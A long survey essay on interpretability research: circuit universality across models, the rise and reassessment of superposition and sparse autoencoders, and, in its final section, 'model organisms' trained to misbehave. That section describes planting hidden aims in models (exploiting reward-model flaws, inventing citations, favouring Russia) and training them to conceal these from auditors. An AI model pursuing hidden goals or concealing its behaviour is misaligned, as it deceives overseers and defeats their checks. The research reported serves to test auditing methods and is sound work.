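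The heads that performed each function kept changing. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head lost most of its ability to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed during these shifts.

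To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues focused on the indirect-object task. The circuit they found in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model resembled the one in GPT-2 small, and they divided it into three steps. For each step, they compared the damage from blocking the heads expected to perform it with the damage from blocking every component that could have affected it. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed fairly steady throughout the rest of training and were also high in larger models.

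The circuits differed between models in some ways. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads, although those in larger models did. In Pythia, the counterparts of GPT-2 small's negative name movers helped performance because they acted mainly on the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

Tigges and colleagues give good evidence that one algorithm persists in one family of models, but weaker evidence that those models use no other. They counted a head only if it passed a test for one of the expected roles, and with a share of 50 or 70%, the models may also reach the answer in other ways. They traced the algorithm in detail for one task, chosen partly because small models can do it, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. All the Pythia models are also closely related, since they share an architecture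 and a training set.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared variants of the same task within each of three models. In all three, for some pairs of variants of the indirect object task, the circuit found for each variant failed to explain the other. Researchers who use different prompts in two models could therefore mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models.

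The search itself also adds noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search in each Pythia model with three separate samples of prompts. Just 1% of the connections found under only one of their five conditions, such as when the tokens were rare, turned up in all three samples. Between 57 and 82% of the connections common to all five conditions did, depending on the model. Two lists of connections from different models could therefore differ considerably even if the models worked in the same way.

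### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

When people say that two models have "the same" circuit, they may mean several things. Trott separates five:

- **Functional:** the components do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous token head.
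- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum criterion for saying that a mechanism recurs in another model, and probably the only one that is strictly necessary. The other criteria can add confidence and show where models diverge. A mechanism's position has to mean its layer, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and two copies of a model could have an identical head under different numbers.

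Trott tried out part of this scheme on a simple case, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The study used Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine random seeds of each, at 16 points in training. Trott ran each model on ten English stories of about a thousand words and calculated the proportion of its attention that each head gave to the previous token.

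In models of every size, strong attention to the previous token began after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score at each point in training. The curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and the curves for models of different sizes averaged 0.95. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The correlations are slightly weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

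Location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token was often strongest in the middle layers, but the depth matched only loosely. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for a harder skill, working out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. Across seeds of Pythia-14M, the skill developed in much the same way, but the layer with the important heads varied.

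Trott measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so a previous token head with no effect on the output would have counted as much as one that feeds an induction head. The results therefore support developmental correspondence and limited positional correspondence, but do not show whether there is functional correspondence.

Trott considers the objection that automatic methods will soon find the circuits in any new model, which would make it unnecessary to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike, if only to make sense of all the results. Relying on automatic methods also requires some generalisation, because researchers have tested many of them on GPT-2 small and a few familiar tasks. Anyone who uses these methods on a new model is assuming that some of what held in those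 tests holds there too.

The choice of tool can also make comparison harder. Sparse autoencoders learn a separate list of features for each model, and *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code, points out that nothing matches the features in one list to those in another. The paper also objects to treating universality as a yes-or-no question. It compared how much models reuse circuits between programming languages and found that the ranking was the same across models but the amount of reuse differed.

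### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that Pythia's small models could do. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose a task that only a much larger model could do. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

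The model has to work out which answer is right and give its letter, A, B, C or D. The 70-billion-parameter version gave the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its score rose to 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge without being able to connect an answer to its letter.

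The usual methods worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that directly raised the score of the right letter. Transferring the activations of all 45 from one question to another recovered almost all of the model's performance. The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output, much as name movers copy names.

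Explaining how these heads choose the letter was harder. A few dimensions of a head's input seemed to represent an item's place in the list, such as "third". If the heads used only this information, they should work equally well with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

This study is better evidence that the methods carry over than that the mechanism does. The smaller Chinchilla models cannot do the task, so they have no working circuit to compare with the larger model's or to study in its place.

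### GPT-Neo and other exceptions

The GPT-2 small circuit for identifying indirect objects consists of attention heads, but interpretability researchers have reported informally that a similarly sized version of GPT-Neo, an open model, does the task by combining MLPs. If so, models of similar size and broadly similar design can use different algorithms even for this simple task. The reports give few details, however, and a full analysis could change this conclusion.

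Wang's team suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but results from GPT-Neo suggest that some compensation can occur without it, perhaps to a smaller extent. GPT-Neo was trained without dropout, as far as the researchers discussing it could recall. One of these researchers found four heads in layer 6 with the attention pattern of induction heads. Removing one of the four made the model's predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. But once the first was gone, removing the other three made the predictions even worse, as if they had been partly compensating for its loss.

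Reported exceptions need as much checking as reported matches, as another of GPT-Neo's oddities shows. Its token embeddings all seemed to point in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. But they shared one large constant component, and subtracting it reduced the average similarity to about 0.002.

There is also some evidence from models that differ more. Trott cites work that found similar circuits in models trained on different languages, so at least their training data differed.

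### Which kinds of claim have carried over

| Kind of claim | Evidence that it carries over | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A type of head exists | Good: induction heads in Anthropic's models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and name movers in GPT-2 small and Pythia | Heads with the same behaviour may work differently inside |
| The algorithm | Moderate: indirect objects in GPT-2 small and in Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | One simple task, and GPT-Neo may be an exception |
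| Time of emergence | Good: induction heads form after a few billion tokens in both Anthropic's models and Pythia | Few kinds of component, and no skills that only large models have |
| Location | Poor for individual heads, limited for layers | Relative depth across different families |

Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small has reason to look for a similar algorithm in another model, but no reason to expect it in the same heads. They still have to examine the new model, much as a biologist who uses one species as a guide to another still has to study the second.

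The comparisons also provide little evidence about whether shared architecture, training data or training objective matters most for a mechanism to recur. Induction heads are the best-understood case. Olsson and colleagues changed the training data of some small models from a broad mixture to books alone, and the heads still formed in the same way, whereas changing the architecture altered when and whether in-context learning appeared. Tigges and colleagues kept both the architecture and the data fixed, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two on the indirect object algorithm. Every language model in these comparisons learned to predict the next token, so the effect of the training objective remains untested.

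## Superposition: how a few examples set a research programme

Researchers can often guess what an attention head, such as an induction head or a name mover, does from where it attends, but neurons were harder to interpret. MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer, yet in the early 2020s many researchers stopped trying to read their neurons one at a time and began training second networks to interpret them. Their main reason was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The case for superposition began with a few examples from one image classifier. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find those examples, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread them.

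### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit

Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Chris Olah, Cammarata and others at OpenAI studied its neurons by collecting the photographs that activated each one most, and by generating artificial images that activated it even more. The researchers could immediately interpret some neurons, such as those for curves and dog heads. Others were harder to interpret, including one that responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and almost all the neurons in the last layer.

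Neurons that encode several features are a serious obstacle to reading circuits from a network's weights. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of two neurons that each encode five features. A single weight between them governs 25 connections between features, and nobody can tell from the weight which of these the network uses.

In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to explain the mixtures. A neuron that detects cars appeared to feed into several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network had stored the car feature in the dog neurons to save space. A later neuron could then recover it by looking for a combination of activity in the dog neurons that no dog would cause. They called this superposition, and in March 2020 they published the circuit in *Zoom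 In*. A reader who recommended the article at the time thought its claims were specific and testable enough to build a field on.

### Two features in one dimension

The circuit was one example, and it did not show when a network would gain from such an arrangement. In September 2022 an Anthropic team addressed that question in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The toy model works as follows:

1. The researcher invents a list of features, x, most of which are zero for any given input.
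2. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx. Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature.
3. The network tries to recover the original list: x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b adds a constant to each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
4. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x̂ and x as small as possible.

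When there are more features than dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the others, an effect researchers call interference.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The first feature has weight +1 and the second has weight −1, so the single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. In this example, b is zero.

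| Features (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Reconstruction | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1−p)² |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | p(1−p) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | p(1−p) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | p² |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, because they cancel out, so its expected error is 2p². If it instead stores one feature perfectly and always guesses the average value, p, for the other, its expected error is p(1−p). Sharing the dimension is better when 2p² is less than p(1−p), which happens when p is below 1/3. For example, sharing gives an error of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for dropping a feature, if each feature is on a tenth of the time, but 0.5 compared with 0.25 if each is on half the time.

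The threshold of 1/3 applies only to these particular weights. A trained network can shrink the weights and add a small positive bias, and sharing then gives a lower loss than dropping a feature for any p below 1/2. At p = 0.4, for example, the loss is 0.32 with the fixed weights, 0.24 with one feature dropped, and 0.22 with the best shared weights.

This trick needs ReLU because, without it, turning on the first feature would make the network output −1 for the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares reading the stored number with ReLU and with a purely linear readout. As the features become rarer, the ReLU readout recovers almost all the variation in both, while the linear one always misses at least half of it.

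### From the toy to a real network

The calculation proves that overlapping directions can be the best way to store rare features in too few dimensions, and the Anthropic team found that trained toy networks do use them. Real networks may face a different problem. In the toy model, the researcher chooses the features and trains the network to recover all of them. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, and the model is trained to predict the next token, which may not require recovering every feature.

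The worked case also assumes that the features are independent. If two features tend to occur together, the harmful case in the last row of the table becomes more common and sharing becomes less useful. On this theory, a network can plausibly combine cars and dogs only because few photographs require it to recognise both.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result about certain families of yes-or-no tasks that each depend on a few inputs. A network that can compute any task in such a family needs wider layers than one that only stores the answers. The toy network in the equation does no computing in its narrow layer. Its ReLU acts on the output, so h is more like the vector a transformer passes from layer to layer than like the neurons in its MLPs. This difference became important in the dispute of 2026.

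Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are weak evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that many neurons are polysemantic from the theory of how networks store features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. The first feature raises both neurons' activations equally, and the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two feature directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere and the layer stores no more features than it has neurons.

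### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024

If a network has compressed its features, one remedy is to reverse the compression. Researchers had methods for this from sparse coding, a line of work from the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations, a, from the model under study and passes it through two steps:

f = ReLU(E(a − c) + d)
â = Df + c

The list f is much longer than a. Each entry in f is a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to reduce the difference between â and a, plus a penalty on the size of the entries in f. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Training produces a list of candidate features whether or not the activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, as in the toy model. If they are, the columns of D should come to match those directions.

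In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer language model and found candidate features that were much easier to describe than the model's neurons. The researchers could also choose how many features to list. A short list gave a coarse description of the model, and a longer one split the same features into finer ones. This was convenient for users but awkward for the theory, because a network with a definite set of compressed features ought to have a correct number of them.

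In May 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. One of the features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company set this feature to an artificially high level and let people talk to the altered model, it brought almost every conversation round to the bridge. *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, used this example to introduce sparse autoencoders, which it described as a powerful new tool for monitoring and steering models.

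### Poor reconstructions and stronger rivals

The reconstructions were never very accurate. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the best available autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means doing this at several layers, which could make the damage worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the rise in error on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though it is much worse.

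Neel Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders, and guessed that they could be useful despite their poor reconstructions. The uncertainty about evaluation has turned out to be at least as serious as the reconstruction errors. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

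In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also give plausible explanations of untrained networks. A readable list of features is therefore not enough to show that a method has found the features a network uses.

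In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of two ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests: classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled activations. The probe did better, including on requests unlike those in its training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies in which methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse autoencoders.

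A probe only finds what its trainer already knows to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model has some unknown bad behaviour cannot label examples of it to train a probe. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can suggest properties that nobody had thought to test, and this remains the best reason to use them. But this use only requires them to turn up good leads some of the time, which is much less than the research programme's original aim of recovering the true parts of the network.

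### Cammarata returns to InceptionV1

By 2026 Cammarata had moved from OpenAI to the interpretability company Goodfire. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he went back to the network where the idea of superposition began.

Cammarata argues that if the car-to-dog circuit had stored the car among the dog neurons, something later in the network should read it back out, and he found that nothing does. He now thinks the connections were ordinary generalisation and composition. The circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In* and the only one he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published another. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, he also thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and the fronts of cars share. It is less clear how a V shape would explain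 the neuron's response to cat legs.

The experiments with retrained networks are more informative than re-examining old pictures. If neurons become mixed because a network runs out of them, then the fewer neurons it has, the more mixed they should be. Cammarata instead kept the size and training data of InceptionV1 the same and changed its architecture, using improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network, but he found 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret.

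Cammarata then trained versions of the new design across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, rather than neurons that combined cars with dogs. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not by itself produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about whether the original network used superposition, since a clean network of the same size could exist even if it had. So he also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to spread from one subject into neighbouring ones.

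He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training could easily conclude that it responded to two unrelated things.

Neurons in modern language models can take negative as well as positive values, and a "neuron pole" is one of the two signs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2–4%. He warns against taking the numbers too precisely, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, his tools listed unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to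 the *Titanic*. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tools missed because they looked only at the preceding text.

A judge with a loose standard for what counts as related can make almost any neuron look clean. Cammarata acknowledges this, but it makes the 90% figure hard to use as evidence. Tests of what neurons do inside a model depend less on the judge's standard.

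### Tests on language models

The most useful of these tests came a year before the essay, from Transluce, another research organisation. Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average values. On 40 new pairs, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. This circuit was about as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features.

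Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than autoencoder features in comparisons like this one. Arora and colleagues traced most of the difference to the choice of baseline. An MLP computes the activations of its neurons and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. The earlier studies had used the entries of the output vector as their "neurons", although there is no reason to expect each entry to have its own meaning. Switching to the real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap.

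Besides verb agreement, an easy and much-used task, Arora and colleagues examined questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented the state, and altering these neurons changed the answer.

In November 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

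Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

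Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", although the two contexts are different enough that it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

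In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their test doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times. Still, the result points in the same direction as Goodfire's and comes from a different company using a different method.

Shone and Dunlap put neurons to practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. So neurons seem to share the main weakness of sparse autoencoders, which is performing worse than a probe when labels exist, but they need no extra training.

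### What clean neurons would not solve

Specialists had mixed reactions to the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Jacob Hilton, who wrote *AlgZoo*, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Even labelling every neuron would not meet his strict standard for explaining a network. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and thinks it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

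There are now some numbers that bear on this. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one it measured how many neurons the model must keep for each token if its error may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

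| Family of models | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This gives some support to Potts's objection, though it does not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group plans to test separately. Even if all 286,000 neurons came with accurate labels, somebody would still have to explain how they work together to produce one word. Many may make only tiny contributions, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, as verb agreement did in Llama.

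inneratom-ai also found that part of the cleanness in Goodfire's result may come from the choice of model. Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the router chose. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire used.

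Results depend on the texts used as well as the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help in situations nobody foresaw, and asks how well Goodfire's descriptions predict neurons' behaviour on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model first encounters in a prompt. A neuron could have a different function on such texts than on ordinary web pages.

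Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects a kind of superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). The residual stream is the vector that passes between layers, and every layer adds to it. The need for compression is much greater there than in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons write to a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. One piece of evidence is that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

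If Linsefors is right, *Toy Models of Superposition* described a real phenomenon, but it was a mistake to use that phenomenon to explain mixed neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, seems to draw a similar distinction. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

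Overlap in the residual stream would cause problems even if every neuron represented only one thing. A neuron affects later ones by writing to the stream, and researchers can calculate the strength of each connection from the weights. Suppose an early neuron represents dogs and a later one represents cars. If their directions happen to overlap, the calculation will show a strong connection, even though no text ever activates both neurons and the connection does nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour "interference weights".

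Researchers at Anthropic had noticed that many calculated connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but could not demonstrate it in so large a model. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into connections between features, and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect was helpful or harmful. The small model was worth studying because nobody had been able to identify particular interference weights in a trained transformer and connect them to its performance.

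There is also some evidence that neurons are a poor choice in certain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand, because the network spreads its representations over many neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the later improvements that Cammarata credits for cleaner neurons, so both findings could be right.

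### Did the examples cause the programme?

Researchers had practical reasons to give up on neurons, whatever they thought of the car-to-dog circuit. Shone and Dunlap say the field moved away from neurons because they respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

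These two measurements are less decisive than they look because both date from 2023, after *Toy Models of Superposition* had set out its remedies. *Towards Monosemanticity* included neurons as a comparison for the sparse autoencoder. The measurements could confirm a decision to abandon neurons, but they did not prompt it. Before 2022, the difficulty consisted largely of mixed neurons in image classifiers, especially in the late layers of InceptionV1.

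An unreadable neuron can have several causes, such as weak tools, a badly trained layer or compression. Each suggests a different remedy, and the standard examples favoured compression as the explanation, which seems to have affected how researchers read later results. Anthropic's SoLU networks of 2022 had a changed architecture and more readable neurons than ordinary networks, but their designers suspected that the change had made some features clearer by hiding others. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 showed a similar improvement in readability four years later. The flawed baseline that Arora and colleagues corrected may be another case, since people who already believed that neurons were hopeless to interpret had little reason to ask whether the comparison was fair.

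Nobody published a second car-to-dog circuit in six years, which is the most telling sign that researchers did not treat the first as a tentative finding. If they had, they would have wanted more examples before building on it. Instead, everyone learned it, and the toy model made looking for more seem less necessary by showing mathematically why a network might form such a circuit. Cammarata says the canonical examples convinced much of the field, including him. He is well placed to know, but because he is announcing a dramatic correction, he also has some reason to stress how influential the error was.

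However, sparse coding is much older than interpretability, and somebody would probably have tried it on language models even without InceptionV1. Some researchers also kept studying neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite such work from almost every year since 2021. When better methods and AI agents made neurons easier to read, three organisations returned to them within about a year, as we would expect if researchers had left for practical reasons. Most likely, researchers wanted an alternative because neurons were unreadable, and the examples, above all the toy model, determined which alternative they chose.

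The old explanation persists. In November 2026, after Cammarata's essay, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) still defined superposition as a neuron's response to many unrelated concepts, which merges the observation with the theory. The project replaces each part of GPT-2 with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates that part's computation. This may now be unnecessary for the MLPs, but nuppal also replaces the attention heads, which have no neurons to analyse instead.

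## Models trained to misbehave as tests of interpretability methods

Researchers need a way to check their description of a model, whether it is based on neurons or on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model, and benchmarks built on textbook circuits rely on an answer that other researchers worked out by hand. When researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, they know at least part of the right answer. They can then give the model to someone who does not know the fault and record whether that person's methods find it.

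### The 2023 proposal

Researchers began calling such models "model organisms" after *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a proposal by Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger and colleagues worried that an AI system might behave well during training so that it could pursue a different goal once deployed. Nobody had a convincing example to study, and a system good at this would pass the tests designed to catch it. The group therefore wanted to build examples deliberately, learn what causes the failure and see which techniques detect or remove it. They thought interpretability was at least several years away from checking a model for deception, but they expected faulty models to be useful for developing it.

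A model trained to misbehave is like a mouse given a version of a human disease. It is useful only to the extent that its fault resembles the natural one. It has a narrower purpose than the flies and worms that biologists used to learn about living things in general.

Hubinger and colleagues ranked possible demonstrations of misalignment by realism. In the least realistic, researchers train a model directly to misbehave, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. In the most realistic, the behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Most models that researchers use to test interpretability methods are near the bottom of this ranking. Hubinger and colleagues also warned that misalignment might arise differently in these models than in practice, so a remedy that worked on them could fail on misalignment that arose naturally. To address this, they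 suggested inducing the same failure in many different ways.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers usually start from a finished chat model and fine-tune it. They may use transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or invented documents that describe the behaviour or treat a false claim as true. A third method trains the model to prefer whichever of two answers shows the behaviour. They then check that the model shows the behaviour in the intended situations and seldom elsewhere.

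### The auditing game of 2025

The best-known test of this kind is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They used invented documents to teach a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

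Four teams who did not know about the hidden aim searched the model for anything worrying. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams, but so did searching the training data, which contained the invented documents. The game showed that people with full access can find a planted aim, but it did not measure how much of their success came from looking inside the model.

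### AuditBench

A game with human players is hard to repeat, because they cannot play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on transcripts and others on documents, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to admit to it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

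The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested, and the most successful of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, added little overall.

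The exceptions included a group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one such model trained on documents, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards the subject. With two of the prompt-writing tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

How the researchers built the models affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. It succeeded on 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on the models with the stronger training,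 the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Someone who tested only one of these groups could have concluded that the tools help or that they hinder, depending on the group.

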